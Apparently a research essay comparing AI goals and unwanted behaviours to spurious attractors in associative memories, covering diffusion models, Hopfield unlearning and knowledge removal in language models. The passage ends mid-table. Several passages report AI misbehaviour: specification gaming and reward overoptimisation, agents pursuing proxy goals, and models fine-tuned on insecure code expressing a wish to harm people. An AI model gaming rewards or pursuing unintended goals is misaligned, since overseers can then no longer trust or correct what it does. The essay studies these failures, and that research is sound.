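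Marks and colleagues propose a different role for pretraining. In their persona selection model, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each example in that later training is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

This explains well why models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Models trained on the same code did not do so when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it then didn't suggest a malicious character.

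This suggests a source for the bias in the Claude ending. Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests that Anthropic trained for compassion, curiosity and open-mindedness, and the model filled in the rest of the character as "kind of a hippie", including an interest in consciousness and bliss. On this account, the character sets the direction of the bias, which then grows by compounding.

This resembles an associative memory fairly closely, though neither source makes the comparison. Developers specify a few traits, and the model completes the character, much as a Hopfield network completes a damaged pattern. However, the training text would already have contained that character, so it would be more like a stored pattern that nobody meant to recall than a spurious attractor. It would be a mixture state only if the model had blended several characters into one found nowhere in its training text, which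 no one has shown.

The character account also allows for preferences, because a simulated character can have them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains, and whether the underlying model might also have its own goals.

### Taking another route to the same ending

An end state can affect behaviour without being a goal. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed a finished conversation before a set of harmful questions, most models gave safe answers more often than they did without it, and the increase was larger after conversations that had ended in bliss. The researchers are cautious about attributing the larger increase to the bliss, because the blissful and other conversations came mostly from different models. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer. A conversation can change later answers, just as the recalled pattern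 sent the warehouse cart to a particular place, but neither effect shows that anything was aiming for the conversation's end state or the pattern.

The changed-consequences test would show whether a model acts to reach its end state when the usual route is blocked or when a different action leads there. No published experiment appears to have tested this for any of these end states, though a few come close.

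In the 2026 survey, the researchers told copies of GPT-5.2 to chat naturally and not to design frameworks, protocols or numbered versions. By turn 22, the copies had built a branching decision procedure anyway. They could have been working around the ban to reach a goal, but a bias that acts on every reply could also reappear in a new form. When the researchers combined the ban with an instruction to talk about climbing, the conversation remained highly analytical but stayed on climbing in all three runs, although a model with the goal of designing systems could have steered it back to design.

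In a small experiment, Marks and colleagues did vary the consequences. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a task the model tends to choose and one it tends to avoid, cut off just before the result. In one version, where heads led to the preferred task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, half with the sides swapped, it generally favoured whichever result led to the preferred task. Before its later training, the same model gave each result a probability of around 50%. The trained model's choice of word therefore depended on what the word would lead to, but this was a preference between tasks, mainly an aversion to harmful ones.

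Tagliabue and Dung came closer to the subject matter of the Claude ending. They gave three Claude models a simulated building with four rooms of letters to read and answer. One room held letters on topics the model had earlier named as its favourites, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. With no costs or rewards, Claude Opus 4 went first to its favourite topics in nine of ten sessions. The rooms changed places between sessions, so it was following the content rather than a room number.

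The researchers then made the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the room with criticism only 2. In another condition, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the one with criticism earned 20. The share of letters that each model read in its favourite room changed as follows:

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
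| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |

Opus 4 still read more letters there than in any other room in both conditions, while Sonnet 4 mostly went where the reward was highest. The third model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, initially had no clear favourite. The coins are hard to interpret because the researchers never told the models what they were for, and the models could collect them by walking in and out without reading anything.

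This is reasonable evidence that Opus 4 seeks out certain topics and will give something up to reach them. It isn't evidence that the model seeks the blissful ending, because no room offered it. Sonnet 4 sometimes stopped reading and wrote one contented diary entry after another, but it drifted into this without giving anything up to get there.

A direct test could use much the same building. One door would lead to a conversation already in its blissful phase, and another to an ordinary discussion of consciousness, capped in length so that it could not drift into bliss. After the model had visited both, the experimenter would swap where the doors lead and tell the model about the change. A model that wanted the ending would choose the door that now leads to the blissful conversation, while one that only liked the topic would have little reason to prefer either door. A model that merely drifts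 would show no interest in the doors, but might still end up in bliss if left talking to its copy for long enough.

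## Image generators trained on more pictures than they can memorise

Researchers can measure load in an image generator by counting its training pictures, whereas load is hard to measure in a game-playing agent or a language model. They can train the same network on two pictures or on fifty thousand and compare the results. The network reproduces its training pictures when there are few of them and produces new ones when there are very many. In between, it repeatedly produces some pictures that match nothing in its training set, as one might expect of an overfull associative memory.

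### From noise to a picture

The generators in these experiments are diffusion models, the kind used in Stable Diffusion and many other image programs. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture and the network estimates the noise. The amount of noise varies, from light speckling to pure static. To generate a picture, the program starts with static. The network then repeatedly estimates the noise, and the program removes a little of it each time until a clean picture remains.

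One can read this process as a descent in energy. At each noise level some images are more probable than others, and physicists assign low energy to probable states. The network's noise estimate, reversed and rescaled, points in the direction where probability rises fastest, and so where energy falls fastest. However, the network gives only this direction, and its estimates at different points may not be consistent with a single energy function.

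For a finite training set, the ideal landscape has an exact formula. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) explains that it matches the formula for the energy of an associative memory that stores the training pictures. A network that learned its task perfectly could therefore only reproduce those pictures, so a diffusion model produces new ones only because it learns the task imperfectly.

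### The energy of a dense memory

The matching memory is a dense associative memory, one of the newer types in which a close match with one pattern counts for far more than moderate matches with several. In this version, neurons can take any value. If dₖ is the distance between the present state and stored pattern k, the energy is

E = −(1/β) × log(exp(−βd₁²) + exp(−βd₂²) + … + exp(−βdₚ²)).

Each update replaces the state with a weighted average of all the stored patterns. The weights add up to 1, and the weight of pattern k is proportional to exp(−βdₖ²), so a larger β shifts weight from far patterns to near ones. No update raises the energy.

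Suppose the memory has a single neuron and stores two patterns, −1 and +1. With β = 2, a state that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.66, then 0.99, then 0.999, so the memory has recalled +1 almost exactly. With β = 0.25, the same state moves to 0.10, then 0.05, and eventually to 0. This spurious attractor, halfway between the two patterns, becomes the only attractor once β falls below 0.5.

In a diffusion model, β equals 1 divided by twice the variance of the noise. If there are only two pictures, they therefore share one minimum when the standard deviation of the noise is more than half the distance between them. Early in generation, the landscape is one broad basin, which splits into smaller ones as the noise decreases.

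*Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) points out that each pattern in the classic network pulls on the neurons only in proportion to its overlap with the present state. If the pull grows exponentially with the overlap, the number of patterns the memory can hold grows exponentially with the number of neurons instead of in proportion to it.

The same weighted average appears in the transformer, the network design behind most language models. In a step called attention, the network compares a "query" with a set of "keys", turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average a set of "values". If all the stored patterns have the same length, the memory's weights depend only on the patterns' overlaps with the state, and one update is one step of attention, with the state as the query and the patterns as both keys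 and values. Pham credits this result to Ramsauer and colleagues. If three patterns have overlaps that, multiplied by the sharpness factor, are 3, 2 and 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the factor is five times larger, the first pattern gets more than 99% of the weight.

The resemblance does not mean that a language model stores its goals as attractors in its attention steps. The keys and values usually come from the text the model is processing, not from a store of training examples. The network also computes the keys and values separately and applies one update per layer, whereas an associative memory repeats the update with the same patterns until it settles.

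### Sorting the generated pictures

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, looked for spurious attractors in trained diffusion models, and Pham's thesis gives a fuller account of the experiments. The team used four collections of pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and photographs of churches (LSUN-Church). For each collection they trained 38 models on training sets of different sizes, from two pictures to the whole collection. Each model then generated four times as many pictures as it had trained on, and the researchers sorted them as follows:

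| Type | Close match in the training set? | Close match among the other generated pictures? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Yes | Not needed for the label, but expected |
| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalised | No | No |

If a model keeps producing the same picture from different random noise, that picture probably has a basin of attraction. One model produced the same picture of a shirt with a single sleeve more than once. Its training set had many shirts with two sleeves or none, but not this one.

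In all four collections, memorised pictures dominated when the training set was small, and generalised ones dominated when it was large. At sizes in between, the share of spurious pictures rose and then fell. For CIFAR-10, it peaked at about 4%, with 5,862 training pictures.

The exact share depends on how many pictures the model generates, because a spurious attractor counts only if the model lands in it at least twice. When the researchers generated eight times as many pictures as the training set contained, instead of four times as many, the peak rose to about 6%. The same rule might also explain the fall after the peak. If spurious attractors became so numerous that the model rarely landed in the same one twice, the sorting rule would label their pictures as generalised.

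A second experiment makes it less likely that most generalised pictures came from undetected attractors. The researchers added noise to a finished picture and had the model remove it, then increased the noise until fewer than 16 of 20 noisy copies returned to the original. Memorised pictures withstood the most noise, spurious ones somewhat less, and generalised ones hardly any. Generalised pictures should have withstood more noise if most of them had come from attractors.

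Pham reports these results as basin volumes, which makes the differences look larger than they are. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions a ball with a 1% larger radius has nearly 19 trillion times the volume. The volumes show the order of the three types, but the radius is a better measure of how much disturbance each can withstand.

The team also measured how steeply the energy rises around each picture. For MNIST and LSUN-Church, memorised pictures generally lay in the steepest valleys, followed by spurious and then generalised ones. For CIFAR-10, the three types overlapped heavily. A few hand-picked pictures from Stable Diffusion fitted the same order. Exact copies of training pictures lay in the steepest valleys, and near-copies, such as those with a different rug or curtains, lay in less steep ones. Nobody has searched Stable Diffusion's training set and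 output thoroughly enough to confirm that the near-copies are spurious attractors.

### Wider networks and larger training sets

If the spurious pictures come from a shortage of room, a larger network should be able to memorise more pictures before they appear. The researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with networks of different widths:

| Collection | Weights in the network | Training pictures at the spurious peak | Weights per picture at the peak |
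|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 million | 2,568 | About 3,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.7 million | 5,862 | About 6,100 |
| LSUN-Church | 27.4 million | 4,862 | About 5,600 |
| LSUN-Church | 109.7 million | 6,086 | About 18,000 |

The peak moved in the expected direction, but not in proportion to the network's size. Quadrupling the number of weights moved it by a factor of 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and only 1.25 for LSUN-Church. So no fixed ratio of pictures to weights corresponds to the Hopfield network's limit of 0.138.

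Some of the apparent effect of limited network capacity may be due to limited training time. Every CIFAR-10 model trained for 500,000 steps, with 128 pictures per step except in the smallest sets. Each picture was therefore used about 11,000 times in a set of 5,862 but only 1,280 times in the full set of 50,000. Pham cites Bonnaire and colleagues, who found that the training time needed for memorisation to begin grows in proportion to the number of pictures, but his own experiments did not vary training time. The comparison between network widths is more reliable because both networks trained for the same number of steps, although a wider network may also memorise faster.

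Pham found a similar delay in models that generate text by repeatedly correcting random words. He trained models with about 24, 135 and 384 million weights on growing shares of a text collection, then replaced some words in a sentence and checked whether the model restored them. With little training data, the models restored sentences they had trained on but altered new ones, even where no word needed changing. With enough data, they restored both equally well, so new sentences had become about as stable as training sentences. The largest model needed the most data to reach this point. These models have no energy function, so a network can evidently have basins of attraction without one.

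### Two, nine and a thousand points on a circle

A landscape in 3,072 dimensions cannot be drawn, so the team also trained small diffusion models on points in a plane, all on a circle of radius 1. An ideal model would generate points all the way round the circle, including places where it had seen no training points.

With two training points, the model memorised both, and its energy had one minimum at each. With nine, new minima appeared away from the training points. These had lower energy than the training points nearby, whereas "Walter, grey" in the sixteen-neuron network had higher energy than the stored patterns. With a thousand points, the minima merged into a valley that ran round the whole circle.

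In the limit of infinitely many points, Pham derives the energy exactly. At distance R from the centre it is

E = R² + 1 − (1/β) × log I₀(2βR),

where I₀ is a standard function called a modified Bessel function. When β is large, this is close to (R − 1)². The angle has dropped out of the formula. A point pushed off the circle, say to R = 1.2, has an energy of about 0.04 and rolls back, but a point pushed along the circle stays where it is. The circle as a whole attracts, while no single point on it does. Generalised pictures seem to be like this, which would explain why the model hardly ever produces the same one twice.

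The nine-point case doesn't fit the idea of a full memory very well. If the nine points are evenly spaced on the circle, neighbours are 0.68 apart, while the noise at the end of generation has a standard deviation of only about 0.003. At that noise level, the exact formula gives nine separate minima, one at each training point, so the extra minima must come from the way the trained network fills in the space between the points. The network also had enough weights to store the points, with hundreds of thousands of weights for only eighteen coordinates.

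The low regions between the patterns are more likely to come from training's tendency to favour smooth landscapes than from overload. A smooth landscape that has to be low at nine places on a circle tends to be low between them too, and this would happen even in a network with plenty of spare capacity. Load in an associative memory is measured per neuron, not per weight, so nine patterns in two dimensions is a load of 4.5, but the exact formula still works at that load once the noise is low enough.

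### When an unstored attractor is what the designer wanted

For decades, physicists treated spurious attractors as defects, which they are when the goal is recall. But the designer of an image generator wants pictures that are not in the training set, so an attractor nobody stored may be progress toward that goal. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) describes generalization as a failure to store all the training examples, and Pham and colleagues call spurious attractors the first signs of generative ability.

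The evidence supports calling these pictures "first signs" in the sense that they appear at training-set sizes where the models are starting to produce new pictures. As Pham acknowledges, it does not show that they cause the later success. A new picture may also be a poor one. The shirt with one sleeve is a failed copy if the designer wanted recall, but it isn't a very good new shirt either.

The shirt looks like a blend of a sleeved shirt and a sleeveless one, but Pham stresses that a spurious attractor need not be a mixture of training examples. He thinks some of these pictures may come from a mechanism proposed by Kamb and Ganguli, in which a diffusion model assembles new images from small patches of different training pictures. In a mixture state, by contrast, every stored pattern in the mixture helps set the value of every neuron.

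Classic Hopfield networks can also have useful attractors that nobody stored. In *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) created 20 patterns, which they call prototypes, and 100 damaged copies of each, flipping every neuron with probability 0.2. They stored only the 2,000 copies in a network of 256 neurons, a load of 7.8 patterns per neuron, which is more than fifty times the usual limit.

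None of the stored copies was stable, but prototypes were, because the Hebbian rule adds together the effects of all the copies. Each stored pattern raises or lowers the weight of every connection by one unit. A damaged copy changes a weight in the same direction as its prototype would if both neurons are intact or both are flipped, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It changes the weight in the opposite direction with a probability of 0.32. A hundred copies therefore produce an average net change of 36 units per connection in the prototype's direction, the same as storing the prototype 36 times without damage, while each copy contributes only one unit in its own direction.

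The same network also had about as many ordinary spurious attractors as stored copies. McAlister and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could tell these from prototypes by how strongly each neuron's input supported its current value. A classifier trained on ten networks worked well on a hundred others. The classifier can tell prototypes from other attractors, but nothing in the network makes a prototype desirable. Someone who needed to recover a particular damaged copy, perhaps because the damage was evidence, would regard the prototype as an error.

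A proxy goal is unintended by definition, so it can't become intended in this way, but a developer may still welcome an unintended habit. For example, an agent that learned to avoid obstacles only because they delayed its reward might keep avoiding them where there is no reward, which would benefit people nearby.

### Whether proxy goals peak as well

The overload account is partly right about these models' outputs. New attractors appear as the training set outgrows what the network can memorise, and a larger network needs a larger training set before they appear. But a spurious picture is not a goal. The model would generate the same one-sleeved shirt whether people threw the picture away or sent it to a factory, and training scores the model only on its noise estimates, not on the effects of its pictures. The model therefore fails the changed-consequences test both during training and while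 it runs.

The account suggests a prediction about agents, although none of these researchers makes it. As training levels become more varied, proxy goals should become more common and then rarer. In a larger network, the peak should come at a greater variety of levels. No published experiment appears to have varied both the agent's size and the variety of its training while measuring which goal it pursued, so the prediction is untested.

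*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that teams of agents performed better on both training tasks and new ones as model size increased, until performance levelled off. These results measure the agents' competence, not which goal they pursued.

Other papers study specification gaming, where the agents' reward was itself wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested agents of varying capacity in four environments with faulty rewards. More capable agents typically earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one, and the true reward sometimes dropped suddenly at some level of capability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) found a weaker effect of size. Larger policies performed better overall, but they over-optimised an imperfect reward by about the same amount as smaller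 ones. Neither result resembles a peak at an intermediate size.

The closest thing to a peak comes from language models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) collected tasks on which larger models did worse, including some where models did an easy distractor task instead of the harder real one. On some tasks the trend was U-shaped, with performance falling with size and then recovering, so failures were most common at an intermediate size. This may have nothing to do with storage, because a medium-sized model might be able to do the distractor task but not yet the real one.

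Goal failures in agents could peak for an equally ordinary reason, without any interference between stored goals. An agent trained on very few levels may memorise a route through each and get stuck in new ones, which is a failure of skill. With more levels it learns to navigate in general, which it must do before it can competently pursue the wrong goal. If some levels distinguish the two goals, training on still more levels may teach it the right one.

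An experiment in CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past the coin, could separate these explanations. Researchers would train networks of several widths on different numbers of levels, with the same amount of practice per level. In one condition the coin would always be at the far right, and in the other it would be elsewhere in a small, fixed share of levels. If ambiguity is the cause, goal failures in the first condition should rise as agents become skilful and then stay high, however many levels they see. If overload is the cause, failures should fall again in both conditions, with wider networks needing more levels before the fall. Researchers could also check whether agents near the peak in failures pursue something between the two goals, such as stopping halfway between the coin and the wall.

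### Proxies in networks with room to spare

Evidence shows that a proxy goal can arise without overload. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues on ordinary training has no term for network size, so a proxy can survive in a network of any size if few training levels distinguish it from the intended goal. Size could matter indirectly, because a larger network may get closer to the best possible reward, so fewer such levels would be enough to rule out the proxy. Proxy goals would then become steadily rarer as networks grow, with no peak.

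Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to find a single object in five-by-five mazes, and produced different preferences by changing only the random seed. Such a task seems unlikely to exceed the network's capacity, and all the agents had the same capacity, so differences in capacity can't explain their different preferences.

Greater capability could even make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with one internal model of what its actions do and another of what is rewarding. If the second model is biased, improving the first makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. This agent may represent its wrong goal clearly, whereas an overfull memory fails because it can't keep its patterns apart.

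Agents do show something like a blend of goals, but again without any sign of overload. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and scored each object by how much the agent favoured it. For 89.7% of the pairs held back from this calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never seen.

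The agents kept some of their preference for features of the first object after training on the second. So an agent that trained on a blue ring and then a red cross would tend to favour blue things and rings as well as red things and crosses. A blue cross combines a feature from each stage, though it was never the agent's goal, much as "Walter, grey" combines parts of different stored patterns.

However, the order of training matters for these agents. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new one. Reversing the two stages could change their final preferences significantly. The Hebbian rule adds up the patterns, so a Hopfield network ends up with the same connections, and the same mixture states, whatever order the designer stores them in.

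## Unlearning in a network of 32 neurons

The paper that introduced "Walter, grey" was mainly about weakening such spurious attractors. Hopfield and colleagues proposed running the storage rule in reverse, which works without anyone having to identify them.

### The 1983 experiment

They stored five patterns in a network of 32 neurons, started it in a random state and let it settle. Then they weakened the state it reached by changing every connection by 0.01 of the amount that storing that state would, in the opposite direction. A hundred such steps on the same state would cancel storing it once. They repeated the procedure from new random starts.

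The effect of unlearning can be seen in each state's accessibility, the share of random starts that end there. Before unlearning, the most accessible of the five memories attracted about three times as many starts as the least accessible. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and lowered the combined accessibility of the spurious attractors. But according to the paper, too much unlearning eventually destroys the stored patterns as well. In the same issue of *Nature*, Crick and Mitchison proposed that dream sleep performs a similar kind of unlearning in the brain.

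Hopfield and colleagues explain the evening out by the shape of the energy landscape. Deep valleys tend to be broad, so random starts reach them most often. Each visit makes the valley shallower and narrower, so later starts are more likely to end elsewhere. Unlearning weakens a state based only on how often the network reaches it, so it would weaken "Walter, grey" equally no matter where that state sent the warehouse cart.

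This argument doesn't explain why unlearning weakens spurious attractors more than it weakens memories. According to the paper, only a detailed analysis does. The sixteen-neuron network is small enough to show one reason.

### What one step does to the energy

By the energy formula, storing a pattern lowers a state's energy by (N/2) × m², up to a constant, where m is their overlap. Unlearning is storage with a small negative strength, −ε. One step therefore changes the energy of any state by

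ΔE = +ε × (N/2) × m²,

where m is now its overlap with the state being unlearned.

With sixteen neurons and ε = 0.01, one unlearning step on "Walter, grey" raises its energy by 0.08, from −6 to −5.92. The step also causes collateral damage: each of the three stored patterns has an overlap of 1/2 with "Walter, grey", so each rises by a quarter as much, from −8 to −7.98. A pattern with an overlap of 0.1 would rise by only a hundredth as much, and one with zero overlap would not rise at all.

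The damage from unlearning one target is small, but it adds up over several. The network has eight mixture states, and unlearning one also unlearns its mirror image, which leaves four targets. Every stored pattern has an overlap of 1/2 or −1/2 with each of the four. After one step on each target, the energy of every stored pattern has risen by 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, as much as that of each mixture state.

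The stored patterns nevertheless survive longer because each of their neurons starts with an input of 13, while the weakly held neurons of a mixture state start with only 5. One step on each of the four targets lowers all these inputs by 0.12. After 42 such rounds, the weakest inputs in the mixture states are negative, so those states are no longer stable. The stored patterns still have inputs of about 8, and they and their mirror images are now the only resting states.

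From then on, every random start ends in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and each further step weakens a memory directly. Repeatedly subtracting the same four mixture states instead would make the stored patterns fail after 109 rounds.

This calculation assumes that none of the first 42 rounds lands on a stored pattern. In the real procedure some do, so the memories lose support faster.

### Whether the method needs to find spurious attractors

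McCallum (2007), in *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks*, repeated the procedure in networks of 100 neurons that stored one pattern after another, with a burst of unlearning after each. The share of random starts that ended in spurious attractors was usually much lower than without unlearning:

| Patterns stored so far | Without unlearning | With unlearning |
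|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 11% |
| 10 | 64% | 21% |
| 14 | 92% | 53% |
| 22 | 100% | 69% |

The benefit was uneven, and with twelve patterns it almost vanished (77% against 73%). The newest pattern usually had the widest basin, so most of the unlearning acted on it.

McCallum also tried a cruder remedy, shrinking every connection by 10% with each new pattern. At first this kept slightly fewer patterns stable than unlearning did, but over a long sequence it kept more. He suspects that unlearning also works partly by shrinking large connections. Hopfield and colleagues had tried limiting the size of the connections and found no comparable improvement. They thought this was presumably because a limit doesn't depend on which states are accessible. McCallum's result suggests that this dependence matters less when patterns arrive one at a time.

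*Eigenvector dreaming* (Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues, 2023) describes more precisely what unlearning changes. A network's connections can be split into independent components, each with a direction (its eigenvector) and a strength (its eigenvalue). Unlearning mostly weakens the strongest components and hardly changes their directions. The researchers then wrote a procedure that subtracts the strongest component directly, without letting the network settle. With this procedure, the network stored almost as many patterns as with ordinary unlearning, and the patterns had basins of practically the same size.

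So random starts are only one way to find which components dominate. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) studies another method that visits no attractors. It subtracts the correlations between neurons that appear when strong noise keeps the network from settling. The paper's approximate theory and simulations both suggest that this suppresses spurious attractors and improves recall.

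Better storage rules can also make unlearning less necessary. *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* points out that rules which correct the connections gradually can store far more patterns than the Hebbian rule without a collapse, and so treats spurious attractors as a less central problem than they first appeared.

### The best dose

Unlearning can restore recall in a network that has stored too many patterns. Benedetti and colleagues found that unlearning makes every stored pattern perfectly stable up to a load of about 0.59 patterns per neuron, well above the Hebbian limit of 0.138. *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi, 2026) roughly estimates the limit with unlearning at 0.86 if up to 2% of the neurons may be wrong.

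How much unlearning helps depends on the load. In Marinari and colleagues' simulations of 200-neuron networks, a network below the Hebbian limit could recall every pattern before any unlearning, and it still could until too much unlearning left it unable to recall any. Above the limit, recall started at zero, rose to a peak as unlearning continued, and then fell to zero. Higher loads needed more unlearning steps to reach the peak.

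The best number of steps also depends on the measure. Benedetti and colleagues tracked the support for the most weakly held neuron in any stored pattern. That support rose, peaked and then disappeared, but the basins were widest well before the peak, when every pattern had only just become stable. Stopping at the peak therefore gives memories that are held more firmly but tolerate less damage to the cue.

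One way to avoid the collapse is to keep reinforcing the stored patterns. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, combined this with the removal of spurious attractors and reached a capacity of one pattern per neuron, the theoretical maximum for random patterns when connections have the same strength in both directions.

Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data*, reached the same limit with a simpler procedure. Each step reinforces a randomly chosen stored pattern and unlearns the state the network reaches from a random start. If that state is the pattern being reinforced, the two changes cancel. At a load of 0.4 patterns per neuron, the trained network could recover a pattern with about 15% of its neurons flipped, and further training did not make the network worse. At one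 pattern per neuron, the patterns were still stable, but their basins had shrunk to almost nothing.

Reinforcement works only if it stays in balance with unlearning. At a load of 0.8, Marinari and colleagues found that recall vanished if there was more unlearning than learning, and was poor if there was much less. Limiting the strength of each connection made recall far less sensitive to this balance. But with this limit, unlearning raised the number of recoverable patterns only from about 4 to about 14 per 100 neurons, far fewer than a well-balanced network without the limit can hold.

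### Patterns that resemble one another

All these capacities are for random patterns, whereas the things a trained AI system learns have a great deal in common. Serricchio and colleagues built patterns from a shared set of features and found them easier to store than random ones, even though similar patterns usually interfere more with each other. At a load of one, these patterns still had wide basins, so the network could hold even more of them. The researchers suggest that their procedure picks up the shared features and uses them.

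The same procedure worked poorly when the patterns were biased, with most neurons on in every pattern. Doi, Ohzeki and Ricci-Tersenghi fixed this in *Daydreaming algorithm for Biased Patterns* (2026) by subtracting each neuron's average value before learning or unlearning. The network could then recover patterns with about 15% of their neurons flipped, whether half or 80% of the neurons were on.

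They also tested the effect of making the strengths of the network's main components more equal. Moving the strengths halfway towards their average left the basins unchanged, but making them all equal shrank the basins. This fits Benedetti and colleagues' finding that basins are widest before unlearning has finished levelling the strongest components.

When patterns were both biased and built from shared features, recall got slightly worse after very long training, so constant reinforcement does not always remove the need to stop at the right time. Doi and colleagues don't yet know why recall got worse.

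### Telling spurious attractors by their shape

A designer who could recognise a spurious attractor could unlearn it and leave the memories alone. But total energy doesn't reliably distinguish spurious attractors from memories. In McCallum's network of 100 neurons, it separated the two when the network stored five patterns. With fourteen, most of the spurious attractors had lower energy than the stored patterns. Basin size also failed to distinguish them near capacity.

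Robins and McCallum proposed a better measure in *A robust method for distinguishing between learned and spurious attractors* (2004). They sorted the neurons by how firmly each one holds its value, from weakest to strongest, and called the result an energy profile. A stored pattern has a fairly flat profile because storing it supports all its neurons equally. A spurious attractor has a steep profile because the patterns that produce it agree on some neurons and conflict on others.

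For "Walter, grey", the total input of the four weakest neurons divided by the total for the four strongest is 20/84, or about 0.24. For a stored pattern in the same network, where all the inputs are equal, the ratio is 1. In an example from McCallum's thesis, with 100 neurons and five stored patterns, the ratio of the ten weakest to the ten strongest was 0.138 for a spurious attractor and 0.496 for a stored pattern.

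The ratio still worked fairly well near capacity, but the best threshold fell from about 0.4 with five patterns to about 0.2 with fourteen. A designer who used 0.2 throughout would accept many spurious states as stored patterns in a lightly loaded network. With four patterns, only slightly more than half of the accepted states were actually stored patterns.

McAlister and colleagues used the whole profile instead of a single ratio, which usually worked better. In the networks where they stored only damaged copies of 20 prototypes, a typical classifier correctly labelled 99.2% of spurious attractors and 95.6% of prototypes. But only about 3% of the states it labelled as prototypes were prototypes, because prototypes were rare. Most of the states wrongly labelled as prototypes were damaged copies, which are not stable, so running the network would rule them out. Even then, only about 44% of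 the remaining states would be prototypes.

The classifiers' performance also depended on which networks they were trained on. Those trained on networks with 10 prototypes did noticeably worse on networks with 20. Most of those trained on very heavily damaged copies, where the prototypes themselves were usually unstable, failed badly on networks with stable prototypes.

### Three predictions for trained AI

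None of these papers makes predictions about trained AI. But if unwanted behaviours there resemble spurious attractors, three things should follow.

Removing a behaviour should harm whatever overlaps with it inside the network, and should harm closely related abilities more than distant ones. In a Hopfield network, the harm from one unlearning step grows with the square of the overlap. A trained network need not follow that formula, but damage unrelated to any reasonable measure of overlap would count against the comparison.

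An intermediate amount of removal should also work best, since too little would leave the behaviour in place and too much would destroy wanted abilities. Training on the abilities to be kept should widen the range of safe amounts. Wanted abilities should improve during removal only if interference was impairing them, since a memory below capacity recalls no more patterns after unlearning than before.

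These two predictions are weak tests of the analogy because they would probably hold for any system that stores many things in shared weights. They also assume that the removal is directed at the right target. Random starts can provide that direction in a small memory because mixture states have less support than stored patterns. The CoinRun proxy earned full reward in training, so there is no reason to expect an undirected method to weaken it first. Someone would have to specify the target, as engineers do when they remove knowledge from language models.

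The third prediction is that unwanted attractors should be detectable by their uneven stability, with some parts of the state held firmly and others barely held at all. To test this, researchers would need a network that demonstrably settles into stable states, and examples of such states whose origin they already know. They could disturb one part of each state at a time, measure how strongly it recovers, and set a threshold for how uneven the recovery must be to mark a state as unintended. They could then check whether that threshold identifies unintended states in networks they did not use to set it. This method might miss a proxy goal that training reinforced directly, because its recovery could be as even as that of an intended goal.

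## Removing knowledge and habits from language models

To remove knowledge from a language model, engineers usually collect one set of texts with the knowledge it should lose and another with knowledge it should keep. They then adjust the weights until the model predicts the unwanted texts badly, while trying to keep its predictions good on everything else. If the comparison with associative memories is right, the damage to the remaining knowledge should depend on how much structure it shares with the removed knowledge inside the network.

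### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning harder. Earlier studies varied the texts or the unlearning method but kept the model fixed, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the model's structure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied the model while keeping the texts and methods fixed.

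The researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. A technique called Selective Gradient Masking then controlled which weights each article could change. Biology articles changed only the reserved part. A random tenth of the other articles trained the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. The six models used this technique for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training.

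To check the result, the researchers compared each model's internal activity on biology texts with its activity on other texts. The two became easier to separate as the share of masked training rose, with most of the change between 40% and 60%. The separation between two groups of non-biology texts grew only a quarter to a third as much. The technique therefore mostly did what the experiment needed, although the resulting models were closer to two clusters than to six evenly spaced steps.

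The researchers then used three standard methods to try to remove knowledge of biology from every model. They compared the damage when the average error on biology texts had risen by 0.4, meaning that the model gave the correct next word roughly a third less probability than before.

| Method | What it does | Cost to retained knowledge in the least entangled models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Gradient Ascent | Raises the error on biology while training on other texts | About 4 times lower |
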